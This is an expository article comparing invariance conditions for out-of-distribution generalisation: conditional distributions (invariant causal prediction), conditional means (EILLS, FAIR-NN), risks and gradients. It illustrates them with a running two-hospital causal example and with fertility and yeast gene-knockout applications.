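# Invariance conditions for out-of-distribution generalisation: conditional distributions, conditional means, risks and gradients compared

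## Environments, causal predictors and what it takes to identify them

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of predicting well on data that follow a different distribution from the training data. Invariance methods address this problem by using training data from several environments to find a predictor with some property that stays the same across them. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a laboratory condition or a period, whose data follow one distribution. The hope is that the property will also stay the same in new environments. Researchers have proposed several such properties, which differ in when they hold and in how many bad predictors they rule out.

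Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, pools the data from all environments and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss, so the predictor can rely on any pattern that lowers the loss. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels in desert, so the network can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Pooling also hides how patterns vary between environments. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to doubt that it will last.

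We can draw conclusions about new environments from the ones in the data only if we assume something about what can differ between them. In this literature, the assumption is usually causal. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the example of using data from ten countries to build a predictor that should work in every other country.

### Structural causal models and a running example

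A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. If the equation for Y contains X, changing X changes Y, but changing Y does not change X through that equation. The direct causes of Y are its parents, the variables that Y directly affects are its children, and all variables downstream of Y are its descendants. In a linear model, the causal parameter is the list of coefficients in Y's equation, with a zero for every covariate that is not a direct cause.

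One small system will serve throughout:

- X1 has mean zero and variance v.
- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1.
- X2 = Y + noise of variance w.

The noise terms are all independent and Gaussian. Environment A has v = 1 and w = 4, and environment B has v = 4 and w = 1. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X1 the patient's exposure to its cause, and X2 a test result that tracks severity with some error. Hospital A has patients with similar exposures and a crude test, while hospital B has more varied patients and a better test. X1 is a parent of Y and X2 is a child of Y, so the causal parameter is (1, 0).

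The system adapts an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the noise of Y also changes between environments. Here that noise stays fixed, as in a similar example in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021).

Now fit Y by least squares on both covariates, with coefficients a for X1 and b for X2. The best coefficients leave an error uncorrelated with each covariate, which gives two equations:

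- av + bv = v
- av + b(v + 1 + w) = v + 1

The first equation gives a + b = 1. Subtracting it from the second gives b = 1/(1 + w), so a = w/(1 + w), and neither coefficient depends on the variance of X1. The solution is (0.8, 0.2) in A and (0.5, 0.5) in B. Neither is the causal parameter. Given X1, Y still contains noise of variance 1. X2 is an effect of Y and carries information about that noise, so least squares gives X2 weight, and gives it more weight when X2 is more precise. The coefficients differ between the hospitals because the precision of X2 differs. Regressing on X1 alone gives a slope of 1 in both hospitals.

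For any predictor with a + b = 1, the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + b²w. The table gives this error for four predictors and adds a third environment where the test is much noisier.

| Predictor | Coefficients | Error in A | Error in B | Error if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least squares in A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Least squares in B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
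| Least squares on A and B pooled equally | (0.71, 0.29) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 2.14 |

The pooled predictor has lower error than the causal one in both training environments, so its training error gives no sign of a problem. Its error becomes higher than the causal predictor's once w exceeds 6. In the original example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the incentive to rely on the effect is even stronger, and least squares gives it a weight of 0.91 in one training environment and 0.95 in the other.

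### How environments can differ

The mildest kind of change is an additive intervention, which adds an independent term to a variable's noise and leaves the equations unchanged. Environments A and B are both examples, since A adds noise of variance 3 to X2 and B adds the same amount to X1, starting from a baseline with v = w = 1. Additive interventions can also shift a mean, and they can affect many variables at once. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, mention gene knock-out experiments, where switching off one gene can have unintended effects on others.

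A do-intervention goes further and replaces a variable's equation with a value or distribution set from outside. If the test machine breaks and reports 10 for every patient, then with v = 1 the pooled predictor's mean squared error rises to about 9.2, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. An environment can also change an equation without removing it, for instance by reversing the scale of the test so that X2 = −Y + noise.

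The last kind of change acts on the outcome itself. If Y = X1 + noise becomes Y = 3·X1 + noise, no predictor learned from the old relation can be expected to work. Every method therefore has to forbid some changes to Y, but the methods differ in which ones. Peters and colleagues in their main results, like Bühlmann, require both the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise to stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues let the variance of that noise change within a finite range, provided the expected value of Y given its direct causes does not change. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use a linear model that permits additive interventions on both Y and unobserved variables. These choices determine which invariance conditions the causal parameter can satisfy.

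For this, the analyst only needs to know which environment each data point came from, not which variables the environment has disturbed.

### Haavelmo's observation

The causal predictor's row in the table is constant for a general reason, which Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. Haavelmo considered equations such as y = ax + noise and x = by + noise, in which each variable affects the other, and showed that ax is not the expected value of y given x. To interpret the coefficient a, he imagined a government that holds national income at a chosen level by adjusting its spending. To predict the result, one changes the equation for income and keeps the equations for consumption and investment the same. On this reading, the coefficient a describes how y responds when somebody sets x, which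 can differ from the slope of a regression on data collected beforehand. Later authors simplified the procedure to deleting the controlled variable's equation, which became the do-intervention.

Interventions on other variables leave the outcome's own equation unchanged. If no environment changes that equation or its noise, and the noise is independent of the direct causes, then Y has the same distribution given its direct causes in every environment. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann says, because this distribution depends only on the equation and the noise. Economists call the underlying property autonomy. The result holds for the complete set of direct causes, and Peters and colleagues warn that invariance can fail if a direct cause is left out or replaced by an indirect one.

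Bühlmann shows that the causal parameter in a linear model also minimises the worst-case squared error over all environments that leave Y's equation unchanged. In the running system, any nonzero weight on X2 gives an error that grows without limit as w grows. With that weight at zero, the error still grows without limit as v grows unless the coefficient on X1 is 1. The argument relies on shifts of unlimited size, and other predictors can do better when future shifts are bounded.

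A latent confounder, meaning an unobserved variable that affects both a covariate and the outcome, can make the regression of the outcome on its direct causes differ between environments. Suppose some unrecorded trait raises both exposure and severity, so that the noise in X1 and the noise in Y have a covariance of 0.5. The regression slope of Y on X1 is then 1 + 0.5/v, which is 1.5 in hospital A and 1.125 in hospital B, even though the equation for Y has the same coefficient of 1 in both. Shen and colleagues represent confounding in this way, as dependence between noise terms, and point out that the distribution of Y given its observed direct causes then generally changes between environments.

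### Validity and uniqueness

Haavelmo's observation leads from causes to invariance. Learning a predictor from data requires the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, which Bühlmann remarks hardly anyone had considered before Peters and colleagues. This inference can identify the causal predictor only if that predictor satisfies the invariance condition under the assumptions made (validity) and no other predictor does (uniqueness). With data from a single environment, for example, every predictor is invariant, so validity holds but uniqueness fails.

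More environments help only if they differ in ways that rule out non-causal predictors. Here, the test is whether Y has the same distribution given the chosen covariates in every environment. If the two hospitals differed only in v, with w = 4 in both, least squares on X1 and X2 would give (0.8, 0.2) in each, with the same error distribution, and would pass the test just as the causal predictor does. If they differed only in w, Y would have the same variance in both, and a predictor that uses neither covariate and always outputs zero would pass. Because A and B differ in both v and w, the only set of covariates that passes is X1 alone.

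Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, turns these two failures into two conditions on the environments. The first requires every set that contains a descendant of Y to show a change between some pair of environments. The second requires the same of every set that omits a direct cause. Either condition can fail without the other, though people often combine them into a vague demand for "sufficiently diverse" environments. Even together, they do not make the direct causes the only invariant set. If a third covariate is neither a cause nor a descendant of Y, the set containing X1 and that covariate is also invariant, since the covariate adds no information about Y once X1 is known. The direct causes are unique only as the smallest invariant set. This particular ambiguity seems harmless for prediction, because the extra covariate gets no weight and the predictor is the same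 function.

Intervening on every covariate does not guarantee that the causal predictors can be identified either. Peters and colleagues construct a case with two direct causes, P and Q, where Y = P + Q + noise and Q = −P + noise, and P and the noise in Q have the same distribution. One environment sets P to zero and another sets Q to zero. Y has the same distribution in both environments and in the data without interventions, so the empty set passes the invariance test. The example is fragile because it depends on an exact cancellation, but near-cancellations would be hard to detect in a finite sample.

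There is a trade-off between validity and uniqueness. The causal predictor satisfies a less demanding condition in more settings, possibly including confounding or interventions on Y, but such a condition also admits more of the wrong predictors. Calling a condition "weak" can therefore mean either that the causal predictor satisfies it under the mildest assumptions or that it needs the least variety in the data to exclude all other predictors. Papers do not always state which meaning they use.

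### Causal and stable predictors

A predictor is stable if its relation to the outcome, or its error, stays roughly the same in new environments, whether or not it is causal. For example, a laboratory measurement that reflects a patient's hidden condition does not cause the illness, but it predicts the illness well as long as laboratories keep taking the measurement in the same way.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a model of this sort. The outcome is Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is unobserved, and a non-causal covariate X = C1 − C2 + noise is a proxy for C1. C1, C2 and both noises are independent with variance 1. When fitted to unshifted data, the best predictor from C2 alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If the mean of C1 then rises by 2, the errors become 6 and 2.5, so X helps more than before. If instead X picks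 up extra noise of variance 16, the error of the predictor that uses X rises to 5.5, while the other stays at 2. The best choice of covariates therefore depends on the shift.

The mean shift in C1 also shows that using only observed direct causes does not guarantee stable predictions. The error tripled even though C2 is a real cause of Y and the equation for Y never changed. An invariant predictor can also predict poorly, as Arjovsky and colleagues note of a regression on no covariates in their example.

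### The four conditions in outline

Four quantities are the main candidates for what should stay the same across environments. Conditional distribution invariance requires the outcome to have the same distribution given the chosen covariates in every environment. Conditional mean invariance requires this only of the outcome's expected value, and is closely related to requiring a single predictor to be optimal in every environment. Risk invariance requires the predictor's expected loss, called its risk, to be equal across environments. Gradient invariance requires the derivatives of the risk with respect to the predictor's parameters to be equal across environments or, in a looser version, requires their weighted average to match the gradient in a reference environment.

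In the running example, the causal predictor satisfies all four invariance conditions. Given X1, the outcome is Gaussian with mean X1 and variance 1 in both hospitals, and the risk is 1 in both. The gradient of the risk at (1, 0) is (0, −2) in both. The second entry is nonzero because a small positive weight on X2 would lower the error in both hospitals, at the same initial rate.

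## Identical conditional distributions: invariant causal prediction

A set of covariates satisfies conditional distribution invariance if Y has the same distribution given those covariates in every environment where their values can occur. In a linear model, this means that regressing Y on those covariates gives the same coefficients and the same error distribution in every environment, and that the error is independent of the covariates.

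Peters and colleagues built a procedure on this condition, called invariant causal prediction. It takes data labelled by environment and returns a set of covariates:

1. For every subset of the covariates, including the empty one, test the hypothesis that the subset satisfies the condition, at a chosen error level α such as 5%.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the covariates that belong to all of the kept subsets.

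If the test rejects every subset, the method returns the empty set, a convention stated in the journal version, *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016). An empty output means that the data support no causal conclusion, not that Y has no causes.

### The four subsets of the running system

The running system has two covariates, so there are four subsets. The table shows the regression of Y on each subset in hospitals A and B, and in a hospital C with the baseline values v = w = 1. All variables are Gaussian with mean zero, so the coefficients and the error variance determine the whole conditional distribution.

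| Subset | A (v = 1, w = 4) | B (v = 4, w = 1) | C (v = 1, w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | error variance 2 |
| {X1} | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 |
| {X2} | slope 0.33, error variance 1.33 | slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 | slope 0.67, error variance 0.67 |
| {X1, X2} | slopes 0.8 and 0.2, error variance 0.8 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 |

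Only {X1} is invariant across A and B, so with enough data the test rejects the other three subsets and the method returns X1.

Suppose instead that the data come from A and C, which differ only in w. The test still rejects both subsets that contain X2, but it now accepts the empty set as well as {X1}. These two subsets have no member in common, so the method returns the empty set.

With B and C, only v differs. The empty set and {X2} fail, while {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, so the method returns their intersection, X1. Picking the passing subset with the lowest error would instead give {X1, X2}, whose error is half as large in both hospitals but which would do badly in a hospital with a crude test.

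### Why the output contains only causes

Let S* be the true set of direct causes, and suppose it satisfies the invariance condition. The test then keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the output is a subset of S*, which means the output contains only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α.

This argument needs no correction for multiple testing, even if the procedure runs thousands of tests, because it depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly keeping another subset can only shrink the output. The method also gives a confidence interval for each causal coefficient, which is the union of the intervals from all kept subsets. These intervals can fail if the test rejects S* or if the interval computed from S* misses the true coefficient, so their guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α.

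The argument does not require the causes to be identifiable. When the environments are too similar, as with A and C, the output shrinks but the guarantee still holds. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, describes the method as conservative when the environments disturb too few mechanisms. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the output but cannot shrink it.

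In simulations with 100 settings and 1,000 data sets in each, Peters and colleagues found that invariant causal prediction selected a false cause in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. The error rates of all the competing methods reached 40% or more. Invariant causal prediction was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54. Invariant causal prediction thus controls false selections better than the other methods, but it often misses causes as a result.

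### What the guarantee assumes

The direct causes of Y must themselves pass the invariance test. For this, the three requirements behind Haavelmo's observation must hold, which *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) also lists: the equation for Y is unchanged, the noise distribution is unchanged, and the noise is independent of the direct causes. These requirements rule out interventions on Y and latent confounding between Y and its causes. Y can still have unobserved causes if they have no connection to the observed causes and no environment changes them, because they then behave like noise.

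The noise requirement is strict. If hospital B recorded severity less carefully, so that the noise in Y had variance 2 there, the test would reject {X1} even though the slope would still be 1.

Violations often make the output empty instead of wrong. If an environment acts directly on Y, then with enough data the test rejects every subset, assuming faithfulness (no independence in the data comes from an exact cancellation of effects). If interventions on Y are rare, Peters and colleagues suggest keeping a subset if it passes once a small number of environments are removed.

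Latent confounding is more troublesome, because a wrong subset may pass the invariance test when the true one fails. Under faithfulness, the output still contains only ancestors of Y (its direct or indirect causes). Bühlmann considers this useful in practice, since an indirect cause still affects the outcome. This guarantee is less reassuring for prediction, because a new environment can change the steps between an indirect cause and Y.

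### When the method finds every cause

For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that the output equals the full set of direct causes, given unlimited data, under any one of three conditions. Each assumes one environment without interventions and adds others:

- **Do-interventions.** For every covariate, some environment sets that covariate alone to a fixed value, which must differ from its mean in the undisturbed data.
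- **Noise interventions.** For every covariate, some environment changes the noise of that covariate alone. If it multiplies the noise by a factor, the mean square of the factor must differ from 1. If it adds a term, the term must have a nonzero mean or a positive, finite variance.
- **Simultaneous noise interventions.** A single further environment disturbs the noise of all covariates at once, by independent random factors or shifts. The factors must have a continuous distribution. The coefficients in the covariates' equations may change as well.

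The proof for single interventions is by contradiction. Suppose a subset that lacks a direct cause passes the test. Its regression error then contains some covariates with nonzero weight. At least one of these does not affect any of the others, and some environment intervenes on it alone. That intervention changes this covariate's contribution to the error and leaves the other contributions unchanged, so the distribution of the error changes and the subset fails the test. For simultaneous interventions, the proof uses the fact that a Gaussian noise term multiplied by a continuous random factor is no longer Gaussian, whereas the error in the undisturbed environment is Gaussian.

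The condition on the mean rules out the earlier cancellation example with P and Q, where both interventions set a variable to zero, its usual mean. The number of experiments is a bigger obstacle, because the single-intervention conditions require one targeted experiment per covariate, including covariates that turn out to be irrelevant. The simultaneous version needs only two environments, but the disturbance must affect every covariate.

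These conditions are sufficient but often far from necessary. An intervention on X1 alone, the only difference between hospitals B and C, was enough. Peters and colleagues show more generally that, except for coincidental parameter values, a single intervention on one direct cause is enough to identify all of them if every other direct cause directly affects it and it affects none of them. Intervening on an effect of Y, as between A and C, only rules that variable out as a cause.

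The method needs only one of Patel's two conditions on the environments, the one about subsets that omit a direct cause. If the target's conditional distribution given each of these subsets changes across environments, every subset the method keeps contains all the direct causes, and the intersection of the kept subsets is exactly the set of direct causes. According to Bühlmann, it is still poorly understood which interventions are necessary in general.

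### Tests for linear and nonlinear relations

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for the linear case. The first fits a regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are consistent with the same coefficients and error variance. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its errors between environments.

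Both can mislead when the true relation is curved. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which the environments shift X1, and

- Y = X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise
- X2 = Y − X1 + 0.5·X1² + noise,

where the two noise terms are Gaussian with equal variance. Subtracting half of X2 from Y cancels the squares and gives Y = X1 + 0.5·X2 + half the difference between the two noises. This error is independent of both covariates, so the linear regression on {X1, X2} is perfectly invariant. The regression on X1 alone is not, because the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie. The method therefore returns X2, an effect of Y, as one of its causes. The example needs finely tuned coefficients. More typically, Bühlmann says, every subset fails the linear test when the relation is strongly nonlinear, and the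 output is empty.

The nonlinear version treats the environment as a variable E and tests whether Y is independent of E given the covariates in the subset. E can also be continuous, such as time. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six kinds of test. The first measures conditional dependence with kernel methods, and the second checks whether E and the covariates can predict the errors of a flexible regression. The third compares predictions of E made with and without Y, and the fourth compares predictions of Y made with and without E. The last two fit one model to the pooled data. One of them checks whether the model's errors differ between environments, and the other checks whether the rates at which Y exceeds predicted quantiles differ.

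No test of conditional independence can be valid for all distributions and still be useful, so each of these tests needs some assumption about the form of the relation. They also miss different kinds of change. Comparing predictions of Y with and without E cannot detect a change in the noise variance, because such a change does not affect the expected value of Y. Comparing the errors of a pooled regression across environments can miss a change in slope. If the slope is 2 in one environment and −1 in another, with equal samples and the same symmetric distribution of X, the pooled slope is 0.5. The errors are then 1.5·X + noise and −1.5·X + noise, which have the same distribution.

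In 27,478 simulations, all six kinds of test kept the average rate of false selections below the intended 5%, but their power was low. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the output and the true set reached only about a third for a variable with one direct cause and about a tenth for a variable with three. Heinze-Deml and colleagues caution that the low error rate does not prove that the tests are valid, because the output could happen to contain no false causes even if a test rejected the true set too often.

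Patel measured this problem using five environments with strong interventions. On linear data, two natural designs rejected the true set of causes in 49% and 100% of runs, where the intended rate was 5%. The design that Patel adopted rejected it in 6% to 9% of runs. Large differences between environments make them informative but also make the condition harder to test. Strong interventions move the environments into different regions of the covariate space, and a test that adjusts imperfectly for the covariates then finds a difference even when the conditional distribution is the same.

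### Fertility rates: predicting from several kept subsets

Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied the nonlinear method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine covariates such as child mortality, income and education spending. The test kept three subsets of covariates at α = 10%. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained the infant mortality rate along with other covariates. The intersection was empty because the two rates are highly correlated and either can replace the other.

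Heinze-Deml and colleagues use defining sets to extract more from such results. A defining set shares at least one member with every kept subset and cannot be made smaller without losing this property. If the test keeps the true set, each defining set contains at least one direct cause. Here the two mortality rates form a defining set, which suggests that at least one of them is a cause of fertility but does not show which.

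The example also shows how to predict when the intersection is empty or incomplete. An intersection need not be invariant itself, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues predict from every kept subset and take the union of the resulting intervals. They left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed between 1973 and 2008. Their intervals, with a guaranteed coverage of 80%, contained the true change in 88% of cases, compared with 61% for intervals from a random forest that used all the covariates. Part of the difference arises because a union of intervals is usually much wider than the random forest's interval. The comparison shows that the random forest's intervals were too narrow on a new continent, but not that the invariant models gave better point predictions.

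### The yeast gene-knockout study

Peters and colleagues tested the linear method on activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. They used 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and pooled 1,479 strains that each lack one gene to form the other. They took each gene in turn as the outcome and left out strains that lacked that gene.

To check predicted causes, Peters and colleagues divided the deletion strains into three parts, looked for a gene's causes using two parts, and tested the predictions on strains in the third. A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the target gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen gene pairs meet this criterion.

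The method found eight pairs that could be checked against the data, and six were correct. Random guessing would get five or more right in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Of the eight top-ranked pairs from each of four competing methods, only one or two were correct. The result depended somewhat on the settings. When Peters and colleagues relaxed their requirement that at least one subset fit the data reasonably well, the method made 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. Bühlmann reports a follow-up analysis from *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016) that ranked the predictions by their stability. The top five were all correct, as were seven of the top nine.

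This is good evidence that invariance across environments carries causal information in real data, even though Peters and colleagues think hidden variables and nonlinear relations probably violate their assumptions here. It is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee. The criterion also counts indirect effects, so it cannot show that the predicted genes are direct causes. Eight pairs are very few for a network of 6,170 genes.

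### The cost of searching all subsets

With p covariates there are 2^p subsets. In another application, Peters and colleagues looked for causes of obtaining a college degree among 13 attributes of American school pupils. These attributes have 8,192 subsets, of which the test kept 1,565. Thirty covariates would give more than a billion subsets.

The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or as soon as the kept subsets have no member in common, since the output must then be empty. Otherwise it has to test every subset. Assuming that Y has at most s direct causes reduces the number of tests to the order of p^s. Another option is to preselect a few promising covariates by ordinary regression. If this selection misses a true cause with probability at most α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α. The yeast study did both, with ten preselected genes and subsets of at most three, which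 leaves 176 subsets per outcome gene.

Preselection is risky because later steps cannot recover a direct cause that it drops. In Patel's simulations with four direct causes, it retained an average of 88% of them when there were 200 covariates and 75% when there were 2,000. When samples are small, the test can also keep too many subsets. With 500 observations and ten covariates preselected from 1,000, it kept an average of 25 of the 210 four-member subsets, along with some single covariates, and the intersection was empty. With 2,000 observations, it kept four of these subsets and no single covariates.

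Later work proved that a closely related search is computationally hard in general, but researchers are still looking for practical alternatives to listing every subset. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) recasts the problem as an optimisation with both whole-number and continuous unknowns. It also describes a Bayesian method by Wu and colleagues that uses a yes-or-no variable for each covariate to indicate whether that covariate belongs to the invariant set.

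### A partial treatment of hidden variables

Peters and colleagues also propose a weaker condition for when a latent variable H affects both the covariates and the outcome. They assume that Y = Xγ* + g(H, noise), where γ* is the causal parameter and g is an unknown function. The environments may change the covariates but not H or the noise. The remainder Y − Xγ* then has the same distribution in every environment, although it is no longer independent of the covariates. The modified test checks only whether some coefficients γ, equal to zero outside the subset, give Y − Xγ the same distribution in every environment.

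The true set of causes satisfies this hypothesis, so by the earlier argument the output is again a subset of the direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. The model even allows Y to affect its own causes. The method can also find all the causes if one of two environments adds to the covariates an independent random disturbance Z that varies in every direction of the covariate space. For any wrong γ, the remainder contains the extra term Z(γ* − γ) in that environment only, so the remainder's distribution differs between the two environments.

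Testing for invariance is computationally difficult here because the remainder is correlated with the covariates, so least squares no longer finds γ*. A brute-force test would have to try a grid of values for γ whose size grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Peters and colleagues left a more efficient test for general interventions as an open problem. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over the causal coefficients instead of testing for invariance.

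## Identical conditional means: what is gained by ignoring the rest of the distribution

A set of covariates satisfies conditional mean invariance if the expected value of Y given those covariates is the same function in every environment. Y then equals that function plus an error that averages zero at every value of the covariates. The variance and shape of the error's distribution may differ between environments.

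Requiring only identical conditional means removes the strict requirement on noise that invariant causal prediction imposes. This makes no difference when the outcome has two classes, such as cow and camel, because the mean is the probability of one class, which determines the whole distribution.

### When the outcome's noise changes

Suppose the noise in Y has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, while v and w keep their earlier values. The table shows the regression of Y on each subset.

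| Subset | A | B | Same distribution? | Same mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | mean 0, error variance 2 | mean 0, error variance 8 | no | yes |
| {X1} | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 4 | no | yes |
| {X2} | slope 0.33, error variance 1.33 | slope 0.89, error variance 0.89 | no | no |
| {X1, X2} | slopes 0.8 and 0.2, error variance 0.8 | slopes 0.2 and 0.8, error variance 0.8 | no | no |

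No subset of the covariates gives Y the same conditional distribution in both hospitals, so with enough data invariant causal prediction returns the empty set. But the conditional mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both, so the causal predictor satisfies the weaker condition.

The empty set now passes as well, because Y has mean zero in both hospitals. Similarly, in a linear model with several independent causes, leaving out a cause whose mean is constant moves it into the error, and the remaining causes still pass. The passing subsets may then have no variable in common, so intersecting them is no longer useful. Methods based on conditional means instead look for the passing subset that predicts best.

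### Environment invariant linear least squares

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, turn this search into a single optimisation problem for linear models. Their estimator, EILLS, chooses the coefficients that minimise

squared error + λ · penalty.

The objective is the expected squared error summed over environments, plus λ times a penalty. For each covariate with a nonzero coefficient, the penalty includes the square of the average product of that covariate and the prediction error within each environment. It sums these squares over covariates and environments.

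Least squares leaves an error uncorrelated with the covariates in the regression. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the predictor is the least-squares fit on its own covariates in each environment. Invariant risk minimisation applies a similar requirement to learned features.

The penalty has to leave out covariates that the predictor doesn't use. With the causal predictor (1, 0), the error is the noise in Y, whose covariance with X2 is 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. A penalty that included X2 would penalise the correct predictor for these covariances.

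| Predictor | Coefficients | Squared error, A plus B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Causal | (1, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Least squares in A | (0.8, 0.2) | 3.4 | 9 |
| Pooled least squares | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With λ = 0, EILLS is pooled least squares. Once λ exceeds about 0.65, the causal predictor has the lowest total of squared error and weighted penalty among all linear predictors. The zero predictor also has no penalty, but its squared error is higher.

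In a finite sample, λ can also be too large. In a simulation with 300 observations per environment, Fan and colleagues found that when λ was about 4,000 or more, the squared error hardly mattered, and random error in the penalty made using only one true cause look better than using all three.

### When EILLS finds the causal parameter

A covariate is called spurious if it is correlated with the noise in Y on average over the environments. EILLS identifies the causal parameter for large enough λ if every subset of covariates that contains a spurious one has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates.

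Fan and colleagues call this condition near-minimal. If it fails for Gaussian data, conditioning on some subset that includes a spurious covariate gives the same mean in every environment, so comparing conditional means cannot rule that subset out.

EILLS's condition is not always weaker than the one invariant causal prediction needs, although they also describe it that way. EILLS needs subsets with spurious covariates to shift, whereas invariant causal prediction needs subsets that omit a cause to shift. In the original hospitals, where the noise in Y has variance 1 throughout, invariant causal prediction found X1 from B and C but nothing from A and C. EILLS instead returns the causal parameter (1, 0) from A and C, but from B and C it returns (0.5, 0.5), which is optimal in both hospitals.

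How large λ must be depends on the size of the bias from spurious covariates relative to how much that bias varies between environments. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with cows on grass and camels on sand. If these pairings hold for 90% of pictures in one data set and 60% in the other, a moderate λ is enough. With 90% and 89%, the bias is large but nearly constant, so λ must be much larger and the method needs more data.

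With p covariates and n observations in each of E environments, the estimation error of EILLS in well-conditioned problems is of order √(p/(nE)) + p/n. The first term is the usual rate for linear regression on all nE observations, and it dominates unless E is large compared with n/p. Spurious covariates therefore need not slow the rate, although they increase the constants.

With enough data, EILLS keeps every important covariate and drops every spurious one with high probability. It may keep harmless covariates that are unrelated to the noise. Adding a second penalty on the number of covariates removes these, and the method then recovers the exact set of important covariates with probability at least 1 − p⁻¹⁰, even when p exceeds n. This result requires the true coefficients to be large enough to detect.

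Fan and colleagues simulated two environments with 12 covariates, including three direct causes and three spurious variables. The squared estimation error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 as the sample grew, while that of EILLS was already about 0.1 with 200 observations per environment. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes with 1,000. Fan and colleagues gave the competing methods the best possible tuning, which made the test harder for EILLS, but the comparison covers only one causal system.

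### What the mean leaves out

Ignoring the variance also discards evidence. Fan and colleagues give an example in which Y = X1 + noise, where X1 and the noise each have variance 0.5, and X2 = s·Y + noise of variance 1. The regression of Y on X2 alone has slope s/(s² + 1), which is the same for s and 1/s. If s is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other, the slope is 0.4 in both, so {X2} passes a test that compares only conditional means.

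Total squared error does not distinguish the two predictors either, because 0.4·X2 has errors of 0.8 and 0.2 in the two environments and the causal predictor has 0.5 in each. A test of the whole conditional distribution would reject {X2} because its error variance differs between the environments. The example depends on an exact coincidence, but it shows that conditional mean invariance can require more varied data than conditional distribution invariance does.

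Another option is to hold a different feature of the distribution constant across environments. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) estimates a linear coefficient that is common to all environments at a chosen quantile of Y. In the variant with changing noise, the median of Y given X1 is X1 in both hospitals. The 90th percentile is X1 + 1.28 in A and X1 + 2.56 in B, so the slope is the same in both hospitals but the intercept differs.

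EILLS checks slightly less than conditional mean invariance. Its penalty only ensures that the error is uncorrelated with the covariates, and an uncorrelated error can still depend on them nonlinearly. The two requirements are equivalent for jointly Gaussian data. For other data, Fan and colleagues suggest adding transformed covariates, such as squares, to the penalty.

### A neural network version

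Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the approach to relations of any shape. Their method, FAIR-NN, trains a neural network g to predict Y and, for each environment, a second network f to detect patterns in the error of g. The second network, called the adversary, may use only the covariates that g uses. Training adjusts f to maximise the average of

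(Y − g)·f − f²/2,

while it adjusts g to minimise the squared error plus λ times these maxima.

Let r be the expected value of Y − g given the covariates that g uses, which is the part of the error those covariates predict. The expression then has the same mean as r·f − f²/2, which reaches its maximum of r²/2 when the adversary f equals r. The penalty is therefore half the mean square of r, and it is zero only if g equals the conditional mean of Y given its covariates in every environment.

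In the variant with changing noise, the pooled predictor has weights (0.5, 0.5). The best predictor using both covariates has weights (0.8, 0.2) in A and (0.2, 0.8) in B, so the adversary in A finds the pattern 0.3·(X1 − X2) and the adversary in B finds its negative. No single correction to g can remove both patterns. Dropping X2 removes them because the adversaries then lose access to X2 too.

Choosing covariates requires a yes-or-no decision about each one, which gradient descent cannot handle directly. Gu and colleagues replace each decision with a smooth random approximation that gets closer to a yes-or-no choice during training. This works in their experiments, but their statistical guarantees apply to the true optimum, which training may not reach.

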